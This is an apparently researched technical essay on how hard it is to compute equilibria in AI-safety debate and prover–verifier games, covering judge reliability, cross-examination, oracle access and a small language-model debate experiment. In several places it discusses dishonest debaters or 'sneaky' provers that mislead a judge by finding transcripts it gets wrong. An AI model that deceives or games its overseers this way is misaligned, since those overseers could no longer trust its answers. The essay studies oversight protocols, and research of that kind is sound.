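A correlated equilibrium uses a mediator, such as a traffic light. The mediator draws a combination of moves at random and privately recommends to each player their move in it, and no player can gain by disobeying. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing correlated equilibria in many succinct games with large numbers of players. The algorithm requires that each player has few enough moves to list and that expected payoffs are easy to compute.

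Debate and prover–verifier games have few players but an enormous number of moves. With 100-bit messages, a correlated equilibrium must satisfy nearly 2^200 conditions for each player, one for each pair of a recommended message and an alternative to it.

A better algorithm could not avoid the difficulty in general, because correlation doesn't change the value v of a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose neither player can gain more than ε by ignoring the mediator. The column player then earns at least v − ε on average, since some fixed reply to the row player's overall mixture of moves earns at least v. By the same argument, the row player loses at most v + ε. Averaging the payoff over the mediator's list of recommendations therefore gives v to within ε, and approximating v that closely is promise-S2P-hard for small constant ε.

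Ahunbay and colleagues require only that no player makes a worst response, meaning a move that does strictly worse than every alternative. Besides potential games, they study general circuit games with many players, each with the same fixed number of moves. In these games the players cannot always all avoid a worst response, and deciding whether they can in a given game is NP-complete.

The proof turns a circuit into a game in which some player is always making a worst response unless the circuit's output can be 1. With m = 3, each input bit of the circuit gets a group of three players, numbered 1 to 3, who each choose 0, 1 or 2. Each player earns the sum of their own number and the group's three choices, modulo 3. The three players therefore earn 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The player who earns 0 would earn more with either other choice, and so is making a worst response.

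The one exception is when the players within each group agree on 0 or 1 and the resulting bits make the circuit output 1. Everyone then receives a bonus of 4. Anyone who deviates breaks the agreement and loses the bonus, so these choices are a full pure equilibrium. The same construction shows that counting the combinations in which nobody makes a worst response is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1.

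When each player's payoff depends on only a few other players, it can be easy to find a combination of moves in which no player makes a worst response. For example, if each player has 28 moves and a payoff that depends on at most three neighbours, such a combination always exists, and a randomised algorithm can find one in polynomial time. In the same games, deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

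Another way to relax the requirement is to let some players fail it. Ahunbay and colleagues require only a fraction α of the players to choose from the top fraction β of their moves. If α is at most β, random play works after a few attempts, because each player chooses a move in the top fraction β with probability at least β. If α is greater than β, the problem is NP-hard. For example, when each player has ten moves, it is easy to ensure that 90% of players avoid their worst response, but hard in general to exceed 90%. If players must choose their best response instead, the threshold is 10%.

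These hardness results don't apply to a game between two players with long messages. If each player picks a 100-bit message at random, the chance that either has chosen a worst response is at most 2 in 2^100. Avoiding a worst response is therefore trivial, but requiring it is no use for oversight, because a debater who writes random characters will almost always avoid one.

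## Which hardness results apply to debate and prover–verifier games?

The hardness theorems assume that a circuit computes the payoffs, that the players may use any strategy, and that the games come in every size. AI protocols meet the first assumption easily. The other two hold only in part, and this affects which theorem applies.

### A judge model as a circuit

A judge model with frozen weights and a limited context window is a circuit. Suppose the judge has 100 billion parameters and reads up to 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. Reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a full window takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. At 1,000 gates per operation, the circuit has about 2 × 10^19 gates. If the judge samples its verdict, the random bits are extra inputs. The payoff table is far larger than the circuit, because a debater who writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary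 of 2^17 has 2^17,000 possible messages.

No hardness theorem applies to a single debate or prover–verifier game. Once the judge and the question are fixed, the game's value is one number, and some very short program prints a good approximation to it, even if nobody knows which one. Hardness theorems describe how the required computation grows across an infinite family of games. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate protocol as such a family, with a finite set of strategies for each debater at every input length and one polynomial-time judge for all lengths. A deployed judge handles only inputs that fit in its context window, so applying the theorems requires imagining that the window grows while the judge stays equally reliable.

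The judge itself doesn't need an unusual design for the games to be hard, because a user can put the hard part in the question. Here is a small example of a prompt for the judge:

> Can p, q, r and s each be set to true or false so that all four lines below are true?
>
> Line 1: p or q or not r
>
> Line 2: not p or r or s
>
> Line 3: not q or r or not s
>
> Line 4: not p or not r or not s
>
> Debater A says yes and debater B says no. A must give a value for each variable. If A's values make all four lines true, A wins. Otherwise B wins. Ignore anything else the debaters write.

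A can win by making p and r true and q and s false. If no suitable values existed, A would lose whatever it wrote, so the value of the game is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. The judge doesn't need to solve the puzzle, only to look up twelve values. With 300 variables and 1,300 lines, it would need 3,900 lookups. A method that approximated the value of every such debate with an error below 1/2 would solve 3-SAT, so approximating the value this closely is NP-hard for any judge that checks these lists reliably, whatever its architecture. The full promise-S2P-hardness of one-move games also requires a judge that can compare two messages, for example two tours, by adding up the length of each.

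A small change to the rules makes the game harder. Suppose A sets p, B sets q, A sets r and B sets s, in that order, and each sees the earlier choices. The judge still does the same twelve lookups. If A makes p true, B can now win by giving s the same value as r, which makes line 2 or line 4 false. A can still win by making p false and giving r the same value as q. For lists of any length, deciding who wins this version is PSPACE-complete.

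These reductions need a judge that is reliable on every transcript. If the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability at most δ whatever the debaters write, the values become at least 1 − δ for "yes" and at most δ for "no", so a gap remains for any δ below 1/2. A low average error rate is not enough, because debaters gain by finding transcripts on which the judge fails. For lists like this one, a developer could use a short program to read the values and check the lines, but most real questions have no such program.

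A judge's errors can also do disproportionate damage in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn from the judge's verdicts what it accepts. For every constant d above 1, they construct problems that a deterministic learner can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner's number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k.

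### The PSPACE theorem for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. It proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is an H for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The proof uses the equivalence of alternation and PSPACE to rewrite a question q as "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …, such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1". Alice plays the defender, Bob plays the challenger, and H judges the result.

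The number of statements determines which problems the debate can settle. With no statements, the judge answers alone, which gives P. One statement gives NP, two give Σ2P, and any fixed number n gives the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy. The result for two statements assumes that Bob reads Alice's message before replying. If they write at the same time, the class is S2P, which may be smaller.

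Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to seven. She says there are four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob picks the upper half. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She then claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and Bob picks 15 to 16. Alice has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can easily check that neither is.

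For numbers of up to 200 bits, this debate takes 200 rounds, while the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps. The judge doesn't have to do this work, but the debaters still need to know the counts.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can find approximate equilibria. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumes the honest debater can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps.

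### Reach and hardness are the same quantity

The PSPACE theorem is also a hardness theorem. Anyone who could compute the value of the prime-counting debate for every claim would know which claims are true, and so could count primes.

The same argument works for any protocol with a gap. Suppose a protocol turns each question into a game whose value is at least 2/3 if the answer is "yes" and at most 1/3 if it is "no". Any method that computes the game's value with an error below 1/6 then also answers the question. Approximating the value this closely is therefore at least as hard as any problem the protocol can decide.

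Conversely, an upper bound on the difficulty of solving a type of game limits which problems that type of game can settle. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) use such a bound in *Writeup* to explain why public debates can't settle problems outside PSPACE. The bound comes from trying one line of play at a time. In general, a type of game can settle exactly the problems that can be translated into approximating its value, because the protocol is itself the translation. A designer who extends a protocol's reach from NP to PSPACE therefore makes its equilibria harder to compute by the same amount.

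Finding good strategies for both sides is no easier than estimating the game's value, because anyone who had the strategies could estimate the value by playing them against each other. If near-optimal debaters for both sides ran in polynomial time, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm could answer the question without a debate protocol.

In prover–verifier games, which have no single value, the difficulty of computing the prover's best response is still linked to the range of problems the protocol can solve. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) uses two kinds of prover, a helpful one that argues for correct solutions and a sneaky one that argues for incorrect ones. It proves that completeness and soundness still correspond to Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier commits first. The proof assumes that the verifier's loss reaches zero, which may never happen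 in training.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares training proposals by the complexity classes they can "access". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, a human limited to polynomial time can give feedback under which every optimal model answers correctly. In the comments, one person argued that if physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, developers cannot build the equilibrium policies that the safety arguments describe. Someone replied that arguments about equilibrium may indeed not carry over to real models, but that this only means looking for guarantees that also work away from equilibrium. Another commenter objected that complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten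 clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P and satisfiability is NP-complete.

### Proposals that go beyond PSPACE

The prime-counting debate works because each claim fits in the transcript. In physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, the limit of 250 characters per argument kept debaters from precisely defining a phrase such as "the displacement of the iceberg", and the dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning helped at the time.

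They introduced cross-examination to prevent this. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew how the argument would develop, and quote the answer to the judge. They report that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

For example, suppose the debaters disagree about a computation whose memory is too large to write down. The honest debater can ask separate copies of the opponent for single bits of the memory at different steps. If the copies' answers all fit a single history of the computation, that history must contain a false step, and the judge can check the few bits involved. Otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge a contradiction.

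The NEXP result for games with a forgetful player supports this claim, since a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate cannot remember later events. In cross-examination each debater can question such a copy of the other, so both players are forgetful, and NEXP is best read as a lower bound. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which updates the earlier list, also puts debate with cross-examination at NEXP, and the classes in that list are lower bounds.

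In the games that Feigenbaum describes, each player picks a complete plan at random before the game starts, so all copies of a player share the same secret choice. In cross-examination, however, the debaters are copies of each other and may be unable to keep such a secret. Barnes and colleagues suspect that their game has no equilibrium, and compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where a team loses if its members show different moves.

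That game has no equilibrium if teammates have to randomise separately. Teammates who do so risk choosing different moves, so a team's best reply is always a fixed move, which the other team can beat. If teammates shared a secret random choice, each team could play all three moves equally often, which would be an equilibrium. The results for forgetful players therefore carry over only if a debater's copies share randomness that the opponent cannot see.

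*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also uses the term "cross-examination", but to mean pointing to a wrong step in a written-out computation. That version is an ordinary public debate and doesn't reach NEXP.

Hubinger's update also raises the class for imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult the model, from PSPACE to EXP. In the new proof, the human asks the model what a given memory cell contains at step t of a computation. The answer depends on a few cells at step t − 1, which the human can also ask about. Even if t is as large as 2^1,000, writing it down takes only about 1,000 bits. An optimal model has to answer all such questions correctly, so it solves EXP-complete problems. Since P and EXP differ, no polynomial-time model can be optimal for every question. The same conclusion for public debate depends on the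 unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

### Debaters of fixed size

Under the PSPACE theorem, debaters can use any strategy, but a developer who trains neural networks fixes their size in advance. Hammond and Adam-Day likewise assume that a finite number of parameters defines each player's strategies. Restricting strategies in this way changes which hardness result applies.

When the debaters are networks of fixed size, a strategy is a list of parameters. The payoff circuit takes debater A's list θ and debater B's list φ as input. It runs A's network on the question to get the first statement, runs B's network on the question and that statement to get a reply, and continues until the debate ends. It then runs the judge on the transcript. The circuit's size is polynomial in the network sizes, the judge's size and the length of the debate.

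The debate is now a one-move game in which each player submits a list of numbers, however many rounds it has, so approximating its value is in promise-S2P. The problem is also promise-S2P-hard if the networks can be set to write any fixed message, because ordinary one-move games are then a special case.

Debaters usually sample their words at random, so the same two networks can produce different debates. A device that Fortnow and colleagues use in another proof can handle this randomness. Each player submits a string of bits along with its parameters, and the circuit combines the two strings into one that has a 1 wherever they differ. The networks use the combined string as their source of randomness. If either player picks its string uniformly at random, the combined string is uniform too, so the other player can't bias it, and the value of the game stays the same.

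The sparse-strategy theorem gives a definite figure for networks with 10^9 parameters of 16 bits each. There are N = 2^(1.6 × 10^10) such networks, and ln N is about 1.11 × 10^10. For ε = 0.1, the number of networks in a near-optimal list is

ln N / (2ε²) ≈ 1.11 × 10^10 / 0.02 ≈ 5.5 × 10^11.

Each network takes up 2 gigabytes, so the list takes up about 1.1 × 10^21 bytes. To compare two such lists, a judge would have to run about 3 × 10^23 debates. These numbers are far beyond practical training, which keeps only a few networks, but they grow polynomially with the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters require a list ten times as long. With unrestricted debaters, the same theorem gave a list of more than 2^1,011 tables for a debate with ten 100-bit messages from each side.

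The value of the restricted game need not match the true answer. In the turn-taking version of the example above, A wins by copying q into r. If A's network could not make r depend on q, A could do no better than make p false and flip a coin for r. B could hold A to a win rate of 1/2 by flipping a coin for q and then choosing s well, so the value would be 1/2 even though A is right. Irving and colleagues note in a footnote that limited capacity can make a game with perfect information behave like one with imperfect information. A real network can easily copy one bit, but it faces the same problem when a winning reply takes more computation than it can perform.

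Size limits matter most when debaters have to handle many questions. For a single question, a network could store a winning first statement. A network of 2 gigabytes has room for at most 16 million unrelated answers of 1,000 bits each. Beyond that it has to compute answers, and where it can't, it may lose while defending a true claim. Promise-S2P is thought to be smaller than PSPACE, but the size limit also changes the problem. The restricted value measures which side has the better networks of a given size, and that side may not be right.

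### Why exact values rarely matter

The EXP-hardness of computing exact values has little bearing on protocols with a constant gap. The hardness comes from having to distinguish values that differ by exponentially small amounts. If a debate's value is always above 2/3 or below 1/3, an estimate with error below 1/6 is enough to tell which. Even a judge that errs in one verdict in a million can shift the value by far more than those exponentially small amounts.

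Private questioning over many rounds is the exception, because it stays EXP-hard even with a constant gap.

Small differences can also matter when a protocol combines many probabilities. In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose a claim is true exactly when 1,000 independent subclaims are all true. If each subclaim has probability 0.999, the claim has a probability of about 37%, but if each has probability 0.9999, the claim's probability is about 90%.

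Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't greatly affect the main claim. If all her arguments are unstable, she can lose even when she is right. They accept this because the protocol can't tell true and false claims apart when the arguments are unstable.

### Succinct games that are easy

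Some succinct games have enormous payoff tables but are easy to solve. In Colonel Blotto, two colonels each divide 100 soldiers among ten battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it, and a colonel's payoff is the number of battlefields won minus the number lost. Each colonel has about 4.3 trillion possible plans, so the payoff table has about 1.8 × 10^25 cells.

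The game is easy to solve because the payoff is a sum over battlefields. The expected payoff on each one depends only on how likely each colonel is to send each number of soldiers there. This reduces a mixed strategy to 1,010 probabilities, one for each battlefield and each number from 0 to 100. These probabilities have to come from plans that use exactly 100 soldiers, which a linear program can enforce by tracking how many soldiers a colonel has used after each battlefield. The program has about 42,000 unknowns, and an ordinary computer can easily solve it.

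Some games between duelling algorithms, in which two procedures compete on the same random input, have a similar structure. Suppose two search engines each rank 100 pages. A user wants one page, drawn at random from a known distribution, and prefers the engine that ranks it higher. There are about 10^158 possible rankings, but the expected payoff depends only on the probability that each engine puts each page in each position, or 10,000 numbers per engine. Any table of these probabilities in which every row and column adds up to 1 comes from some mixture of rankings, so a linear program of moderate size can solve this game too.

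A judge could make debate easy in the same way by scoring issues separately and adding the scores. If two debaters divide 500 words among ten issues, and each issue's score depends only on how many words each debater gives it, the debate is a version of Colonel Blotto. The judge can also score what the debaters say and keep this structure, if each issue has a short list of possible arguments. The method fails if the judge penalises contradictions between issues, because the payoff then depends on combinations of arguments across issues. It also fails if debaters can write any long text on each issue, because finding a winning text for even one issue can be NP-hard.

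If a polynomial-time algorithm can solve every game that a judge sets up, debates with that judge can settle only problems in P. These debates may still help a person, who can't check most problems in P unaided. But a developer with access to the judge's scoring rule could get the same answers by running the algorithm.

The table lists the result that applies to each protocol and the assumption that is hardest to justify in practice. Strategies are unrestricted and, for debates, the gap is constant, except in entries that refer to networks of fixed size.

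| Protocol | Game form | Applicable result | Assumption most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot debate | Zero-sum, with one message from each debater, written at the same time | Approximating the value is promise-S2P-complete | The judge is reliable on every pair of messages, including messages written to mislead it |
| Alternating debate | Zero-sum and public, with polynomially many statements | Approximating the value is PSPACE-complete, or in promise-S2P for networks of fixed size | The honest debater can carry out exponentially long computations |
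| Debate with cross-examination | Zero-sum, with questions to earlier copies of each debater | At least NEXP, if the results for forgetful players carry over | A debater's copies share secret randomness but cannot coordinate their answers in any other way |
| Private questioning | Zero-sum, with separate conversations between the judge and each debater | PSPACE-complete for one round and EXP-complete for polynomially many | Neither debater can learn or predict what the other tells the judge |
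| Prover–verifier games | Not zero-sum, with the verifier committing first | The prover's best response is NP-hard for one message and can be PSPACE-hard for many rounds; choosing the parameters of a fixed verifier architecture is Σ2P-complete | Some permitted verifier is complete and sound, and training finds it |

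## What changes when the judge can be queried but not inspected?

The algorithms described so far can read the judge's circuit. A human judge has no such circuit, and although a model judge does, the usual training methods only run debates, collect verdicts and adjust the debaters. In both cases the judge is an oracle, which gives a verdict on any transcript without showing how it reached that verdict.

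A simple game can become much harder when the players can query the judge but not inspect it. Suppose a debater can win only by writing a secret 1,000-bit password. If the debater has the judge's circuit, finding the password is an NP problem, so it could be done in polynomial time if P equalled NP. A debater who sees only verdicts has to guess, which takes about 2^999 attempts on average whether or not P equals NP. In general, an algorithm that can only look up single payoffs needs on the order of N steps to approximate an equilibrium when each player has N moves.

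### Why best responses are not enough

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, gave each player a much stronger tool, a best-response oracle. It takes a list of the opponent's moves with their probabilities and returns a best move against that mixture in one step. It would find the password in a single call. Even when both players have such oracles, approximating the equilibrium of an N-by-N zero-sum game can take on the order of √N steps, up to logarithmic factors.

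The proof uses a hill-climbing game. Two players each submit a 1,000-bit text, so N = 2^1,000. The judge has a secret score for every text, and the text with the higher score wins. Any text except the best one can be changed by one bit to get a higher score. Both players should submit the best text, in which case the column player receives 1/4 if that text's score is even and 3/4 if it is odd. The value of the game is therefore 1/4 or 3/4, and anyone who can estimate it with an error below 1/4 can tell whether the top score is even or odd.

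A best-response oracle for this game can be exact and still reveal very little. It returns the highest-scoring text among those on the opponent's list and all their neighbours. If the best text is not on the list, every listed text has a higher-scoring neighbour. The returned text then beats the whole list, so no reply could do better, but it moves the player only one step uphill.

Aldous showed in 1983 that climbing a hill like this can take an exponential number of steps, and Aaronson later improved the bound. For some scoring rules, no method can determine whether the top score is even or odd with probability above 2/3 unless it looks up on the order of 2^500/1,000² scores. The oracle looks up at most 1,001 scores for each text on a list. The players must therefore list on the order of

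2^500 / 1,000³ ≈ 3 × 10^141

texts, and writing each one down takes at least one step.

The square root comes from a simple strategy that nearly matches this bound. A player can pick about 2^500 texts at random, with a good chance that one of them is among the 2^500 best. If so, climbing from the best text picked takes at most 2^500 steps. Hazan and Koren use a similar combination of guessing and climbing to find an ε-approximate equilibrium of any N-by-N zero-sum game in about √N/ε² steps. Best-response oracles therefore reduce the time from about N to about √N, which is still impossibly long for texts of any useful length.

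### Why an NP oracle does better

The algorithm by Fortnow and colleagues approximates the value in a number of steps polynomial in log N. This is compatible with the √N lower bound because the algorithm uses an NP oracle, which can do more than find best responses.

In the hill-climbing game, suppose a circuit computes the scores as 1,000-bit numbers. An NP oracle can answer the question "is there a text with a score of at least s?" for any s. Binary search can therefore find the top score in about 1,000 questions, without any climbing. The last bit of that score shows whether it is even or odd.

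In other games, the NP-oracle algorithm relies on drawing moves from a weighted distribution over all N rows. A best-response oracle can't do this because it accepts only a written list of moves, and when several replies are equally good, it may always return the least informative one.

The algorithm needs to search all possible transcripts at once. It would work even with a judge that has no readable circuit if the NP oracle could query the judge on every possible transcript while answering a single question. But no one can ask a person for verdicts on 2^1,000 transcripts, and an ordinary solver for NP problems needs the judge's rule written down.

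### Adding noise to the best response

Chen and colleagues consider a smooth oracle, which adds randomness to the search for a best response. For each move, the oracle adds a random number to the total that the move would have earned against the opponent's past play. It then returns the move with the highest sum.

In the hill-climbing game, a little noise is enough to avoid the long climb. Every text that beats the opponent's text earns the same payoff, so with noise, the reply is equally likely to be any of them. If the players keep replying this way, then on average each reply skips about half of the remaining better texts, and the players reach the best of 2^1,000 texts after about 694 replies.

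The general guarantee is a bound on regret, which is how much more a player would have scored over T rounds by always playing the single move that was best in hindsight. Kalai and Vempala showed that a player who follows the smooth oracle has expected regret on the order of √(T ln N). For N = 2^1,000 moves, ln N is about 693, so regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium.

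The smooth oracle can do the weighted sampling that a best-response oracle can't. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the oracle returns each move with probability proportional to e^c, where c is the move's total. For example, if two moves have totals of 3 and 2, it returns them with probabilities of 73% and 27%. Each extra point multiplies a move's chance by the same factor, just as each lost point does in the NP-oracle algorithm.

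The assumption that the oracle answers in one step hides how much computation it does. The oracle has to attach an independent random number to each of 2^1,000 texts and find the largest sum. For a judge given by a circuit, this is about as hard as what the NP oracle does.

### A debate experiment with noise

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps language models debate. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage, so the judge relied on their arguments and quotations. After each of up to five rounds, the judge could vote or ask for more. Each debater's reward was the probability the judge assigned to its being right. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played all three roles.

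In the control condition, the models always chose their most probable next word. The experiment compared this with three ways of adding noise:

- Each debater saw the judge's probabilities with separate random errors, which had a standard deviation of 0.2.
- The debaters sampled their words at a temperature of 0.8, so they sometimes chose less probable ones.
- The debaters did both.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three conditions than in the control. The combination helped most, and only its effect on correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). It also reduced how often the judge failed to choose an answer (p = 0.035).

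This is weak evidence for the theory. With three noisy conditions, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require p below about 0.017. The debaters also saw a few noisy probabilities for arguments they had already made, whereas a smooth oracle compares noisy totals for every argument they could have made. More varied wording might have helped for reasons unrelated to regret.

### A small set of good arguments

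Low regret of this kind is enough in zero-sum games, but prover–verifier games need a stronger condition, low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much more a player could have earned by choosing a replacement for each move and using it every time it had played that move. If all players have low average swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Standard methods for achieving this take time at least proportional to N.

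*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that each player has a small, unknown set of r good moves. Whatever the opponent does, every good move earns at least 1 and every other move earns at most ρ, for some constant ρ below 1.

Their algorithm keeps a list of moves, starting with a single move and adding best responses to the history of play. Every best response must be a good move, because any good move would have earned more than a bad one. So the list contains only good moves, except perhaps the first, and the algorithm can run a standard method on the list instead of on all N moves. The algorithm's swap regret is on the order of √(T r³ log r), which doesn't depend on N. Ignoring constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 230,000 rounds for r = 10 and about 7 × 10^11 for r = 1,000. The full algorithm also uses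 a smooth oracle to keep ordinary regret on the order of √(T log N) when there is no hidden set.

The pseudocode adds moves only during the first log T rounds. If the opponent changes tactics after that, the best reply may be missing from the list, so the proof seems to require adding moves throughout the game. At most about r moves can be added, so this would not change the form of the bound.

The good moves in a debate are harder to identify. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest grammatical and relevant arguments. But even with only two sensible choices for each word, a debater would have 2^100 possible 100-word arguments, and r³ would be enormous. A much smaller set might contain only the strongest arguments, but an argument's strength usually depends on what the opponent has said. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive outside settings like debate, and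 leave tests on language models to future work.

### How closely does a language model resemble an oracle?

A language model can read an opponent's arguments and write a good reply, but the reply isn't guaranteed to be the best one. In the password game, a model that has never seen the password will not produce it.

Sampling from a language model looks more like using a smooth oracle, because a standard way to sample is to add Gumbel noise to the model's score for each possible next word and pick the word with the highest total. But these scores reflect how likely each word is to come next, not how much the judge would reward the finished argument.

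Training can bring a model's sampling closer to a smooth oracle's weighted draw. Developers often reward a model for good outputs while penalising it for drifting away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of producing a text is the original probability multiplied by an exponential function of the text's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the smooth oracle's draw, except that it also favours texts the original model was already likely to write. Real training only approximates this, because it learns from the texts that the model happens to produce.

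An opponent who stays close to its original model is also easier to learn against. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner who chooses prediction rules while an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary must draw each input from a distribution that makes no input more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. If the class of rules is simple enough to learn from independent examples, the learner needs only an ordinary optimisation oracle and a number of calls polynomial in 1/σ. Some polynomial dependence on 1/σ is unavoidable, because a learner who has to choose a rule before seeing the input can need on the order of 1/√σ steps.

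In a debate, the reference distribution could be the original model's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 0.1. Then the ideal trained model never makes a text more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as before, and 1/√σ is about 150. But if an opponent always writes one text that originally had probability 2^-1,000, then 1/√σ is 2^500, and the lower bound is as prohibitive as in the hill-climbing game.

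### Which classifications still hold?

A result in complexity theory relativises if it remains true when every algorithm in it can query the same oracle. We can treat an unknown judge as an oracle if it always gives the same answer to the same question. This is an idealisation, because real people are not so consistent.

The EXP upper bound for refereed games relativises, because the exponential-time algorithm can query the oracle wherever the judge would. The algorithm may need exponentially many verdicts, but it doesn't need a description of how the oracle works.

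The PSPACE result for public debate also holds, as long as the queries have polynomial length. A polynomial-space algorithm can still evaluate the debate by trying one line of play at a time. Conversely, debate can still decide the result of a polynomial-space computation that queries the oracle. If the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step and that step is a query, the judge can make the query itself.

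The result for private questioning is less certain. The proof that it can settle every problem in EXP with a constant gap depends on arithmetisation, which extends logic gates to numbers other than 0 and 1. An AND gate becomes multiplication, for example, so inputs of 5 and 7 give 35. An oracle that accepts only bits has no such formula, and a person comparing two transcripts can't say what the verdict would be if one of the bits encoding them were replaced by 5. The known proof therefore doesn't obviously carry over to human judges. For questions that depend on a very long series of human judgements, private questioning might settle fewer problems than its EXP classification suggests.

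The hardness results all remain, because a method that worked for every unknown judge would also work for judges with known circuits.

### When the debaters have to learn the judge

Best-response and smooth oracles already have access to the judge's preferences. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to discover those preferences. The debaters know a set of possible judges, but not which one they face. In each round they receive a question, a proposer answers "yes" or "no", a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer is the one the proposer could defend against every possible reply. The debaters never see the correct answer, and they do better the fewer wrong answers the proposer gives.

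Rewarding each debater for winning may not be enough to get correct answers. Suppose the same question, with two possible answers, comes up in every round, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. The strong argument secures a verdict for the correct answer whatever the responder writes. With the weak one, the responder's reply decides the verdict. The proposer isn't told which answer is correct or which argument is strong, so it tries the four combinations of answer and argument in random order, switching only when it loses. If the responder always opposes it, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the responder always gives in, the proposer has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument and then winning every round, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

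A responder who always gives in counts as optimal if the goal is to minimise worst-case losses, because a proposer with the decisive argument would beat any responder in every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the responder's avoidable losses, which are those in rounds that some reply could have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the proposer's losses plus the responder's avoidable losses.

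Even with this better objective, adversarial debaters can be wrong half the time in one example where cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. The correct answer to every numbered question is "no", but to defend it the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge accepts, and the right choice for one question gives no clue to the others. A special question has an unknown answer, and the judge always reveals that answer whatever the debaters write. Cooperative debaters can answer "no" to every numbered question and remember the answer to the special one once the judge has revealed it.

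In the worst case, an adversarial proposer loses at least half of its debates on numbered questions, on average. A proposer that answers at random whenever it gets the special question also loses half, so its worst-case guarantee is just as good. But if every round asks the special question, half of that proposer's answers are wrong.

The example shows only that adversarial debaters' objective permits failure, although Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for such debaters in cases like this. A proposer who remembers the answer to the special question has the same worst-case guarantee and makes at most one mistake.

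They suggest that training agents to cooperate may be a promising alternative. But cooperation would require both debaters to aim for correct answers, and in this setting the trainer can base rewards only on the judge's verdicts. Debate was meant for systems that no one can simply trust to do that.

### The cost of wrong verdicts

Even with cooperative debaters, k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes. The proof uses one question and 4d possible arguments. If the correct answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", the judge says "yes" only when one of the debaters uses a particular secret argument.

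With d = 25 there are 100 arguments, and the debaters can test two in each round. If the judge is always right, they need 50 rounds to test them all. They make 25 mistakes during those rounds if they alternate between "yes" and "no", and none afterward.

Now suppose the judge wrongly says "no" the first ten times the secret argument comes up. The debaters must test an argument 11 times to rule it out, so ruling out all 100 at two per round takes 550 rounds. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that each of the 100 arguments is equally likely to be the secret one. The debaters do best by answering "no" until they see a "yes" verdict and testing each pair of arguments 11 times before moving on to the next. They make no mistakes if the correct answer is "no" and about 280 on average if it is "yes", so they average about 140 overall, even though the judge is wrong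 at most ten times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct label after each prediction, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a lower-order term.

Wrong verdicts can't do much more damage than this. For any set of judges that debaters can learn with d mistakes when every verdict is right, cooperative debaters can use a randomised method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average when k verdicts are wrong. The method runs 4k copies of the best learner, follows the majority's answer, and shows each verdict to only one copy chosen at random, so the k wrong verdicts can mislead at most k copies.

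The lower bound depends on the judge's wrong verdicts falling exactly where they do the most harm. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, two tests would both miss the secret argument only about once in 10,000 times. The judge in the proof is more like a person who repeatedly overlooks the same kind of argument.

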